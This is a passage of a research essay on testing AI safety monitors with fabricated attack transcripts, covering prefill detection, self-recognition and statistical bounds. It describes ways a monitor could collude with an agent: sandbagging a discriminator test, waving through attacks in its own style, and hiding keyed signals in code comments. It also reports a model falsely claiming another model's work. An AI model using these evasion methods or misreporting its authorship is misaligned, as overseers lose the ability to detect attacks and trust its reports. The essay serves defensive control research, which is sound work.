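Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, which sometimes holds the only evidence that a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. Agentic work was a bigger problem than hidden reasoning. Errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and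 2024 and consists mostly of short chats, so it rarely contains the situations in which an agent goes wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri audit scores, ranking them by flagged answers gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising, since Petri stages high-stakes scenarios that models often recognise as tests, while WildChat contains everyday requests. One explanation is that both methods measure a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that ordinary failures such as invented facts may drive Petri's overall scores too. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence on whether recognisable tests distort the results for serious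 misbehaviour.

SWE-Chat, which has 5,851 sessions from 205 public software projects, is a better source than WildChat for coding agents. Lim and Neo needed no private data to build their audits or their reference sample. But they can't check whether the rates of overeagerness they found match those in real use, because only the companies have the records needed. OpenAI has started to let outsiders see some of its internal work. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at the company examining how well its alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

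## Edited transcripts and whether a model recognises its own words

When a developer continues a real session, the agent's actions are still its own. But to get a serious attack, the developer usually has to add harmful steps to the record and attribute them to the agent, as Apollo Research did with its coding transcripts. Research on whether models notice such edits is therefore most relevant to fabricated attacks.

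A prefill is text that someone else puts into a model's own turn. The model receives it as something it has already written and continues from there. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models distinguish prefills from text they wrote themselves, an ability the paper calls prefill awareness.

### Three kinds of insertion

If the inserted text describes stealing data, a model may refuse to continue because theft is wrong, without noticing that it didn't write the text. Political opinions pose a similar problem, since the model may know that an assistant like itself would not express them. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They reworded each question seven ways and kept it for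 a given model only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions.

They inserted text in three places:

- **Reasoning:** the beginning of the model's reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- **Start of the answer:** about the first 25 words of the reply, also cut off in mid-sentence
- **Earlier answer:** a complete reply to the question, after which the user asks for a final choice

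The inserted text argued either for the option the model normally chose or for the other one. In the main experiment, the model under test had written this text on instruction. After the model had continued, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier content had been inserted, and allowed only "me" or "not me" as an answer. GPT-5 separately judged whether the model had shown what the researchers call resistance, which means that it ended up rejecting the position in the inserted text.

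For Opus 4.5, the results with text that opposed its preference were:

| Place of insertion | Detected | Detected, but followed anyway | Resisted, but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never flagged an untampered answer, so its balanced accuracy was halfway between its detection rate and 100%. It ranged from 55% to 68%. Most of the other seven models scored close to chance.

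These figures understate what Opus could do. Under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Letting it reason before answering, or describing the signs of an insertion, raised its score in every condition, although balanced accuracy on earlier answers only reached about 70%. Asking a question that did not mention tampering lowered its score in every condition. As with the questions that Li and colleagues chose for each judge, a low score may only reflect a poorly chosen question.

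### Drifting back without noticing

In one trial, Opus normally preferred a wildflower garden, but the answer inserted as its earlier reply praised manicured lawns. When asked for a final choice, Opus wrote that it would "flip" to the wildflower garden and that its first answer had leaned towards convention. It then wrote that all the earlier content was its own. In 32% to 40% of trials, depending on where the text was inserted, Opus either detected the text or resisted it, but not both.

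Opus detected inserted text mainly by its style and resisted it mainly because of its argument. When another model reworded the text without changing the argument, the odds that Opus detected it were almost five times as high, but there was no clear effect on resistance. When the text opposed Opus's preference instead of supporting it, the odds of resistance were more than 30 times as high, while the odds of detection less than doubled. Gemini 3 Flash relied more on content to detect insertions, and rewording made no difference to its detection.

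Wang and colleagues also tried 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. On these, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. Its usual explanation was a leading question or its own "overthinking". An agent may therefore back away from a misdeed in its record without noticing that the misdeed is fabricated.

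### Imitating the model's own style

Opus had written the insertions itself, yet it still detected about a third of those placed in its reasoning or at the start of its answer. Text that a model writes to support an assigned position evidently differs from what it writes naturally. The researchers reduced the difference by showing Opus five of its own untampered answers to imitate. Detection then fell from 34% to 6% for insertions in its reasoning, from 35% to zero for those at the start of its answer, and from 9% to zero for those in earlier answers.

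This result is encouraging for anyone who edits attacks into transcripts, but the test used short answers to trivial questions and required an immediate verdict. The researchers do not report combining the imitations with the prompting that had raised detection to 95%.

The researchers also had a language model sort the reasons Opus gave when it was allowed to explain. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, mainly a visible tag that opened the reasoning block. The researchers had put the reasoning in the visible reply because outsiders cannot insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models. But the imitations also had the tag, and Opus flagged only 6% of them when it had to answer at once, so the tag alone can't explain how it detected the insertions under that question. A tester who looks for tells in a discriminator's explanations should remove each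 suspected tell and measure whether the score changes.

### The missing comparison group

The researchers also tested edited records of serious misbehaviour, using 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does things like sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an outside server. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, which were revised until Claude Sonnet 4 accepted them as realistic. Each model received a transcript, cut off in its last quarter, as if it had taken the earlier actions itself. It wrote one continuation and then said whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

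All 500 transcripts were fabricated, so "not me" was always the right answer. A model that denied every serious misdeed, real or fabricated, would have scored at least as well. If Opus would also disown 88% of its genuine misdeeds, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 88% on fabricated transcripts and 12% on genuine ones. If it would disown only 10% of them, its balanced accuracy would be 89%. Wang and colleagues point out that they had no genuine transcripts of this kind, because it is hard to get a current model to misbehave that badly of its own accord.

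Other results in the study don't settle which case is closer to the truth. The researchers gave Opus harmless versions of some of the same tasks, carried out by itself or by other companies' models, and asked a similar question. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, which is chance level, so it may have disowned the misdeeds because they were misdeeds. But it rarely disowned the objectionable opinions in the 331 high-stakes questions, which suggests that it doesn't automatically disown everything it disapproves of. The harmless versions also came from a different generator, so the misdeeds may have contained clues to their origin that the harmless work lacked.

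A developer could get part of the missing comparison group by collecting sessions from its own records in which the model misbehaved mildly. It could also prompt the model to produce harmful work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of software projects, and kept the patches in which the model followed them. The model wrote those patches itself, although it was instructed to. If it denied writing them as often as it denied writing fabricated ones, its denials would not be evidence that it could tell the two apart.

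### Hidden tags and credit for success

To get both kinds of example, Wang and colleagues used harmless tasks. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out agentic tasks and held everyday chats, and each model then judged its own transcripts and those of the others. With the simplest question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the bug fixes and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. The wording of the question mattered as much as the task. With two other versions, Opus's accuracy on the bug fixes fell to between 52% and 54%.

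Some of this apparent recognition came from the test software. The researchers used Inspect, AISI's program for running evaluations. When it saved and reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added a tag with an encoded message number to the end of each one. Inspect's viewer did not show the tags, but the model under test received them. Opus cited them in its explanations, and in one case wrote that it would not insert "hidden tracking data" into its replies. On chats, removing the tags lowered the rate, evidently the share of transcripts that Opus disowned, from 34% to 10%. Like the time-to-live values in the 1999 network data, the tags had nothing to do with the behaviour under test.

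Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. In one case, Gemini read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed to have written it, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful repairs. If fabricated attacks fail more often than the genuine transcripts in the reference sample, a model that, like Gemini, claims successes more readily than failures will seem to recognise the fabrications.

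These errors suggest some checks for a developer to make before using edited transcripts to test a monitor:

- Read the exact text that the monitor receives, including any metadata, instead of the version in a viewer.
- Save, reload and format the unedited transcripts with the same software as the edited ones.
- Match the two groups for task, length and success.
- Include harmless edits. If a discriminator recognises these as often as harmful ones, the editing gives them away. If it flags only the harmful ones, it may be responding to the harm.

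In the preference experiment, the insertions that agreed with a model's preference served as harmless edits. Opus detected these somewhat less often than insertions that opposed its preference, but much more often after another model had reworded them. This is good evidence that Opus was responding to the writing itself.

### One replaced message in a conversation

A monitor usually reads a transcript it didn't produce, unlike a model that receives a forged record of its own actions. The last experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the monitor's position. They took 198 conversations from two public collections and had various models write replacements for one of the assistant's messages in each. Each of 14 models then read the conversation and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that message.

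Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.76 and GPT-5.2 with 0.66. GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 0.34, because it usually rated the original messages as more suspicious than the replacements.

The tested models had not written the original messages either, so they could succeed only by noticing that one message didn't fit the others. In one example, the assistant chats casually about crime near an address, then a replacement message written by GPT-4o-mini offers a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 85, citing the sudden change of style. Which model had written the replacement made little difference. Telling a model to imitate another model's style did not make its messages harder to detect, and some judges found them slightly more suspicious. Imitating real examples, as Opus did in the preference experiment, may work better than following such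 an instruction.

A monitor looking for edited attacks would have a harder task in one respect, because nobody would tell it which message to examine. When the 14 models only had to continue the conversation, they mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. But an edit in a coding session has to fit the files and tool results as well as the style, so a monitor has more places to find a contradiction.

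### Recognising text without remembering it

A language model that reads a transcript in a new session has no memory of what it wrote earlier. As *AwarenessBench* (2026) explains, it can recognise its own words only from regularities in the text, such as typical phrasing. Research has produced conflicting results on whether this is enough.

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare pairs of news summaries and pick their own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from a person or one of two other models. When it saw one summary at a time, it denied writing almost all of them, including its own. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The summaries therefore contained enough information to identify their source, even though the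 models used little of it before this training.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found almost no self-recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "not mine" would have been 90% accurate. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. Asked to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For the longer texts, 98% of these answers named a GPT or Claude model. GPT-5's stated reason for one denial was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

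A model's answers can fail to show a difference that its internal predictions contain. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token while it reads a text. If it gives each possible token the probability p, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when the model is sure what comes next. Five large chat models answered the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model was less uncertain while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. The effect was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

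In Llama 3.1 70B, the most closely examined model, the difference was largest when the text appeared in the model's own turn, but it remained when the text appeared in the user's turn. Monitors normally receive transcripts in the user's turn, so a monitor could have access to the same signal, though it might not use it. A developer that can run the monitor on its own computers could compare the monitor's entropy on fabricated and genuine attacks instead of relying on the monitor's answers about authorship.

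### A monitor that is a copy of the agent

Suppose the monitor and the agent are copies of one model, and the developer has another model write the fabricated attacks. A monitor disposed to protect its copies could let through anything it classifies as its own writing. Say it recognises 60% of the agent's genuine attacks as its own and misidentifies 5% of the fabricated ones as its own. If it flags everything else, it will catch 95% of the attacks in the test but only 40% of those in real use. This could happen even if the fabricated attacks look authentic to a person or an unrelated model.

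The agent and the monitor work under different instructions, which could make recognition harder. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write summaries in various roles and then judge, in its usual assistant role, whether it had written them. It identified 89% of its librarian summaries as its own, but only 5% of its pirate summaries. A coding agent presumably writes more like the librarian, so different instructions alone are unlikely to prevent a copy of the agent from recognising its writing. But Llama also identified most summaries by the base model it was trained from as its own, so it recognised a familiar style rather than a particular author.

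A copy can be too lenient without intending to collude. Khullar and colleagues had models write software patches and then rate whether they were correct. When a patch appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In another experiment, a monitor rating its own patches in the same conversation was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction.

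The AUROC stayed at 0.99 for another model's patches, even when the researchers presented them as the monitor's own earlier work. A developer who tested the monitor only on another model's patches would therefore have missed the problem. Telling the monitor that it had written a patch changed its average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues recommend showing the monitor each action in a new conversation, which largely avoids this bias but would not stop a monitor that deliberately looked for its own style.

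To find out whether authorship matters, a developer can test the monitor on equally difficult attacks written by several models, including the agent's own. If the monitor misses more of the attacks by the agent's model, the results from the other models' attacks are too optimistic. The developer could also train a copy of the monitor to tell fabricated attacks from the agent's real work, since Panickssery and colleagues found that models can be trained to recognise differences they miss when simply asked. This comparison also needs transcripts with harmless edits.

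The agent's own model, given examples of its real work to imitate, is the obvious choice for writing attacks in the right style. But a model that might collude could mark the attacks it writes as fabricated. An unrelated model could imitate the same examples instead. Wang and colleagues had each model imitate its own answers, so their results do not show whether an unrelated model's imitation would be good enough.

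## When a discriminator's failure shows that a monitor would be fooled

Suppose a developer matches fabricated attacks to genuine ones in style, task and metadata, and a discriminator then labels only about half of the examples correctly. The developer wants to infer that the monitor's catch rate on fabricated attacks also holds for genuine ones. Part of this inference follows from a theorem, but the rest depends on how capable the discriminator was, whether it performed as well as it could, and which genuine attacks it was given.

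### The total variation bound

A monitor flags fabricated attacks with one probability and genuine attacks with another. The total variation distance between the two distributions of attacks is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. Being flagged is one such event, so the monitor's two catch rates can't differ by more than this distance, however the monitor works.

The best possible discriminator reveals how large the distance is. Let f be the share of fabricated attacks that a discriminator calls fabricated, and g the share of genuine attacks that it wrongly calls fabricated. Its balanced accuracy is

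A = (f + 1 − g)/2 = 1/2 + (f − g)/2.

The best discriminator makes f − g as large as possible, and that maximum is the total variation distance T. For this discriminator, therefore,

T = 2A − 1.

If A is 55%, the distance is 10 percentage points, and a monitor that catches 95% of fabricated attacks must catch at least 85% of genuine ones. That minimum falls to 75% if A is 60%, and to 45% if A is 75%.

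A monitor's verdicts can also be used to discriminate between fabricated and genuine attacks. If a monitor caught 95% of fabricated attacks but only 80% of genuine ones, a discriminator could call every flagged attack fabricated and every missed attack genuine. It would be right for 95% of the fabricated attacks and 20% of the genuine ones, a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. If the best discriminator reaches only 55%, no such monitor can exist.

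Many studies report accuracy on pairs, or an AUROC, and the formula for A does not apply to these. A judge who sees two transcripts has two chances to find decisive evidence. In the case most favourable to the judge, each transcript contains such evidence with probability T, and the judge has to guess only when neither does. Accuracy on pairs and AUROC therefore can't exceed 1 − (1 − T)²/2. The best judge in Souly and colleagues' study picked out the simulated session in 62% of pairs, which implies a distance of at least 13 points, rather than the 24 that the formula for A would give. The highest AUROC that Li and colleagues measured, 0.89, implies that their evaluations and real sessions were at least 53 points apart. Both lower bounds ignore sampling error.

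The bound also covers only one attack at a time. If 10% of genuine attacks contain a cue that fabricated ones lack, the distance is 10 points for a single attack, but a batch of 20 genuine attacks has an 88% chance of containing the cue. A monitor with access to earlier transcripts could use the cue to recognise the whole batch as genuine.

### What an actual discriminator can prove

Nobody has the best possible discriminator. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use classifiers to grade synthetic data and state the relation in terms of the error rate R. For any classifier,

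T ≥ 1 − 2R,

because no classifier can make fewer errors than the best one. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same inequality in terms of accuracy. A discriminator that is right 55% of the time in the long run shows that the distance is at least 10 points, but the guarantee for the monitor requires that it be at most 10 points. A discriminator at 50% shows only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of any two distributions.

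A high score on enough held-out examples shows that fabricated and real attacks differ, even if the discriminator was weak or uncooperative. But a score near chance doesn't limit how different they could be.

Tao and colleagues show that the estimate falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. They can limit this shortfall when the data have a known form. For two bell curves centred on μ and −μ, the average shortfall is at most of the order of

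μ^(−1/3) · (log n / n)^(2/3),

where n is the number of examples of each kind. Eight times as many examples cut this limit to roughly a quarter. The limit is also larger when the curves are closer together, and their simulations showed the same pattern. The method is thus least accurate when the two kinds of data are similar, which is what a developer of fabricated attacks hopes for. Nobody knows what form the best classifier of transcripts would take, so no comparable limit exists for them.

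### Different discriminators, same material

Whether synthetic data passes as real can depend heavily on the discriminator. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) asked two language models whether 20-row tables of census records were real or synthetic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, classified only 51.9% of 287 tables correctly because it called nearly all of them real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified all 50 of the tables it judged. A developer who had tried only Llama would have concluded that the synthetic tables passed as real.

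Gemini usually cited one decisive contradiction. In the real data, each level of schooling has a fixed code, such as 6 for the tenth grade, but a synthetic table might pair the tenth grade with a 4. CTGAN, one of the three programs that generated the tables, also listed people as both husbands and never married in 4.5% of its records. Llama instead cited general oddities, such as the many zeros in the capital gains column, which the real tables contain too.

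Logistic regression, an ordinary trained classifier, did little better than Llama. It separated CTGAN's records from real ones with 53.8% accuracy, while Gemini recognised every CTGAN table from the same dataset. Gemini had the advantage of seeing 20 records at once, but logistic regression is also badly suited to detecting contradictions between two columns because it gives each column its own weight.

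More information sometimes made the discriminator worse. On a second dataset, Gemini recognised all of CTGAN's tables when it saw only the tables, and none when the prompt also included summary statistics. Each of these results comes from about ten tables, half of them real. Technical failures kept the samples small, affecting 3,263 of 3,600 planned calls on the first dataset. The gap between Llama and Gemini is still far too large to be chance.

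In the other study, the discriminator's accuracy depended on which features it was given. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (Eyjolfsdottir and Branson, 2026) describes a model trained to simulate groups of fruit flies. On video, the simulated flies walk, chase and court much as real ones do. The researchers then trained small neural networks to tell real from simulated flies by their movements in a single frame. The networks were right 52% to 53% of the time when they were given one feature that the simulation reproduced well, such as the speed of one wing. With both wings, accuracy rose to 63%. With all 29 movement features, it reached 92% within the first four simulated frames. A network that compared two halves of the real data stayed near 50%, so the procedure was sound.

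Part of the difference was that each wing moved realistically by itself but the two were badly coordinated. A larger part came from features that the simulation reproduced less well. Even with the most realistic of these, the movements of the back legs, a network given just one leg reached 59% accuracy. Fabricated attacks could also have flaws that appear only when features are considered together. A developer might check the transcripts' length, tone and number of commands separately and find nothing wrong, while a monitor detects that long sessions in the fabricated set are always polite.

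### As able and informed as the monitor

The first premise is that the discriminator spots fabrications at least as well as the monitor does. Kissane and colleagues gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the same 20 audits to judge. The models differed greatly in how well they recognised the audits, but which of the two had been the target made little difference. A developer who replaces the monitor with a newer model should therefore repeat the test with a discriminator at least as capable as the new monitor.

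The usual way of measuring evaluation awareness isn't designed to find the limit of what a model could recognise. Li and colleagues prompted their judges instead of fine-tuning them, to avoid overestimating the ability. But for a developer who wants to rely on a discriminator's failure, overestimating the ability is safer than underestimating it. Training the discriminator on labelled examples makes it more likely to find whatever the monitor could find.

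The discriminator also needs all the information that the monitor receives. One version of the fly simulation produced flies that mostly stood still, even as real flies walked through them. A network given only body positions rated this version as comparatively realistic, because a motionless fly keeps the real pose it started with. A network given movement data distinguished the simulated flies from real ones much more reliably.

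A monitor has access to some things that are hard to give an outsider. In Lim and Neo's continuation audits, every recorded session came from Claude Code, but none of the three targets was a Claude model. They point out that a target might notice it had not written the earlier part of the session. Their scan for suspicion covered only remarks about testing, so it would have missed this. They also suspect that a shared model family affected their realism scores. The judge was a DeepSeek model, and in one of the three scenarios it rated the audits of another DeepSeek model 5.5 points below the sessions they continued. With nine combinations of scenario and target, one gap of this size could easily be chance. If the effect is real, a judge from the monitor's own family may notice things that other judges miss.

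These considerations favour a copy of the monitor as the discriminator, trained for the task and given the monitor's full input.

### Honest answers

A copy of the monitor is also the discriminator with the strongest incentive to lie. If the monitor would cooperate with the system it watches, its copy presumably would too, and the copy would benefit if the developer trusted the fabricated attacks. It could recognise every fabricated attack and still score 50% by answering at random. If it reversed its answers instead, its score would fall far below 50%, revealing that it could tell the attacks apart.

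Easy examples, such as ELIZA among the chatbots, expose a discriminator that isn't trying at all. But a strategic discriminator would label them correctly and pretend to be fooled only by the convincing fabrications.

A model can get the same low score without failing on purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised fewer insertions when Wang and colleagues asked whether it had written every word itself but did not mention tampering. The wording probably caused the drop, but a tester who saw only the lower score could not rule out that the model was pretending not to recognise the insertions.

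Methods that don't need the model's cooperation, such as training a separate classifier on the transcripts, are more trustworthy here. Probes and measurements of the model's uncertainty can reveal a difference that the model does not report. Training the model to discriminate also helps, because the model would have to resist the training to keep its score low. But the models that Panickssery and colleagues trained to recognise their own summaries had no evident reason to hide the ability, so that experiment doesn't show that training would overcome deliberate concealment.

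### Future attacks

The guarantee applies to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the reference sample, but the developer cares about future attacks. Total variation distance is a metric, as *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) notes, so the distance from fabricated to future attacks is at most the distance from fabricated attacks to the reference sample plus the distance from the reference sample to future attacks. Suppose fabricated attacks are 10 points from the reference sample. If 20% of future attacks are of an entirely new kind and the rest resemble the reference sample, future attacks are 20 points from it. The two distances add up to 30 points, so a 95% catch rate on fabricated attacks guarantees only 65% on future ones.

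A discriminator test measures only the first distance, and existing reference samples give reason to worry about the second. Li and colleagues say their public collection is unlikely to match any company's real traffic. Lim and Neo took their 30 reference sessions from work with Claude Code in which the user wrote English and the agent wrote all the code. That sample would not cover an attack by a different agent, or one in a project where people write much of the code.

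Every reference sample is missing the attacks that nobody noticed, which are probably the most skilful. Attackers will also change their methods once they learn which ones fail. A developer with several years of records could check for such changes by training a discriminator to separate older attacks from newer ones. Success would prove that attacks had changed and put a lower bound on how much, but failure would not show that they will stay the same.

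### Rare cues

A good average can hide a few attacks on which the monitor fails completely. Suppose 5% of genuine attacks have a cue that no fabricated attack has, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. The best discriminator labels an attack genuine if it has the cue and fabricated otherwise. It correctly labels all the fabricated attacks and 5% of the genuine ones, so its balanced accuracy is 52.5%.

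Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of a test gives the number of examples needed to detect such a small advantage. With a 5% significance level and a power of 80%, the condition is

0.025 · √n = 1.645/2 + 0.842 · √(1/4 − 0.025²),

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for 95% and 80%. The solution is n ≈ 2,470, more than three times the 746 transcripts that Li and colleagues collected. Yet the monitor could miss every attack with the cue. The bound still holds, since the monitor's catch rate on genuine attacks is at most 5 points lower than on fabricated ones, but that is little comfort if one of the missed attacks is catastrophic. An agent that knew about the cue could also put it in every attack that mattered.

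The same arithmetic applies when the cue is in the fabricated attacks. If a judge could recognise one in 20 of Lim and Neo's audits with certainty and treated the rest as before, the audits' win rate would fall by about 2 points. Lim and Neo's 95% confidence interval included deficits of up to 4 points, so their experiment can't rule out such a cue.

Accuracy is an inefficient way to look for rare cues, because the discriminator's classifications of most examples are close to random and add noise. Counting only its most confident classifications requires far less data. With 135 attacks of each kind, there is about an 80% chance that at least five genuine attacks contain the cue. If no fabricated attack contains it, a split of five to none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, use a classifier's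 output to calculate a lower bound on the distance, which they interpret as the smallest fraction of examples that indicate a difference. In this example, that fraction could approach 5% with enough data.

All these calculations assume that the discriminator uses the cue. If only the monitor uses it, the discriminator's accuracy stays at 50% no matter how many examples the tester collects.

### Secret signals

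Cryptographers have precisely defined differences that only some observers can detect. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali considered an eavesdropper who knows two possible messages and sees one of them encrypted. They called for encryption under which no efficient procedure can identify the message noticeably more often than guessing would. Yao had applied a similar idea to probability distributions generally in *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (1982). Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient discriminator's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the length k of the secret key grows.

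Such distributions can be almost as far apart as possible. A generator that stretches a random 100-bit key into a 200-bit string can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random strings is practically 1. A discriminator with unlimited time could try every key and would almost always be right. If the generator is secure, as cryptographers believe some are, any discriminator with realistic resources would have an accuracy near 50%.

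An agent and a monitor that shared a key could exploit this. Whenever the agent wrote a code comment, it could try different wordings until a keyed calculation on the text produced ten zero bits, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average. The comment would look ordinary to anyone without the key. The monitor would repeat the calculation and let the attack through if it got the same result. A fabricated attack written without the key would pass this check about once in 1,024 times.

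Copies of one model might not have to agree on a key, since they share the same weights and might independently settle on the same rule. In that case, only another copy could act as a discriminator and find the signal, and its honesty is in doubt. Current language models would probably struggle to do cryptographic calculations without tools, and a trained classifier has a fair chance of finding simpler signals, such as an unusual word. The developer could also have an unrelated model reword every transcript, genuine or fabricated, before the monitor reads it. Rewording should remove signals in the phrasing but not those in the agent's choice of actions, and it might remove details that the monitor needs.

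### Base rates

A monitor may detect some difference between genuine and fabricated attacks but still be unable to use it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an attack is genuine are the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under a genuine attack than under a fabricated one. If 999 of every 1,000 attacks are fabricated, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the monitor needs evidence 999 times likelier under a genuine attack to reach even odds. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might need roughly 99% confidence before they change their behaviour. To be that sure an attack is genuine, the monitor would need evidence about 99,000 times likelier under a genuine attack.

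Fabricated attacks can deter a monitor from colluding even if a discriminator recognises them easily, provided there are enough of them. Suppose only one of 1,000 attacks is genuine, and a monitor classifies 90% of both kinds correctly. It would mistake about 100 fabricated attacks for genuine ones, and would probably recognise the real one. If it let through every attack it judged genuine, it would fail about 100 tests for the sake of one real attack.

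Rare cues and secret signals weaken this protection. If no fabricated attack contains the cue, its presence proves that an attack is genuine, whatever the base rate. But if testers put the cue in just one of every 1,000 fabricated attacks, by design or by accident, it is only 50 times as common among genuine attacks as among fabricated ones, and an attack with the cue has a 5% chance of being genuine. A large and varied set of fabrications is therefore valuable even if many are unconvincing. A secret signal is stronger evidence the longer it is. With ten zeros, the odds that an attack is genuine are about even, and with 20 the probability rises to 99.9%.

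The argument works only if the fabricated attacks reach the monitor in real use, mixed with everything else. If the monitor can detect that testing has ended, thousands of tests before release don't change the odds that a later attack is real. The fabrications must also be varied, since a monitor that recognises the template behind all 999 can dismiss them together.

Base rates also help only against a monitor that weighs its chances of being caught. The network detectors of 1999 were not trying to evade a test, so adding more fabricated attacks with the same flaw would have inflated their results just as much.

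### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives the assumption that most limits what each result can show about a monitor. A discriminator that clearly succeeded could tell fabricated attacks from real ones and answered honestly, so the remaining uncertainty is whether a monitor would respond to the same difference.

| Case | Discriminator | Reference sample | Result | Weakest premise |
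|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated air base (Mahoney and Chan) | Detector that reads one byte | Traffic from one university server | Found 45% of attacks in the simulation, none after real traffic was added | Reference: one server represents all real traffic |
| Synthetic profiles (Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis) | 100 online workers | Profiles combined from two leaks | 51% right among those who saw a difference | Ability: an intruder may know more |
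| Honeywords | Programs with password statistics and personal details | Leaked passwords | Up to 68% right, where chance is 5% | None needed to show a difference |
| Airport X-rays (Riz à Porta and colleagues) | 51 screeners | None | 34% of images had a realism problem | Reference: no genuine threats |
| Ordinary coding tasks (Souly and colleagues) | Leading models of 2025, judging pairs | Sessions of AISI staff | Best judge right in 62% of pairs | Reference: everyday work, not attacks |
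| Audits with real resources (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 sessions of one researcher | Win rate of 32.8% | Ability: the order of the pair sways the judge |
| Benchmark transcripts (Li and colleagues) | 12 prompted models | 333 mostly public transcripts | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 | Reference: only 13 sessions with misbehaviour |
| Refined audits (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | The model under test | 40 real transcripts | Win rates of 6% to 26% | Honesty: the judge helped write the audits |
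| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | More than 200,000 real conversations | Balanced accuracy of 49.9% | Reference: hardly any serious harm |
| Continued sessions (Lim and Neo) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, also the auditor | 30 public sessions, 10 with misbehaviour | Win rate of 42%, against 43% for the originals | Ability: a cheap model |
| Forged misdeeds (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | Disowned 88% of the transcripts | Reference: no genuine misdeeds |
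| Synthetic tables (Slokom and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Real census records | 51.9% and 100% right | Ability, in Llama's case |
| Simulated flies (Eyjolfsdottir and Branson) | Small neural networks | Movements of real flies | 52% to 53% right with some single features, 92% with all | Information, when the network saw one feature |
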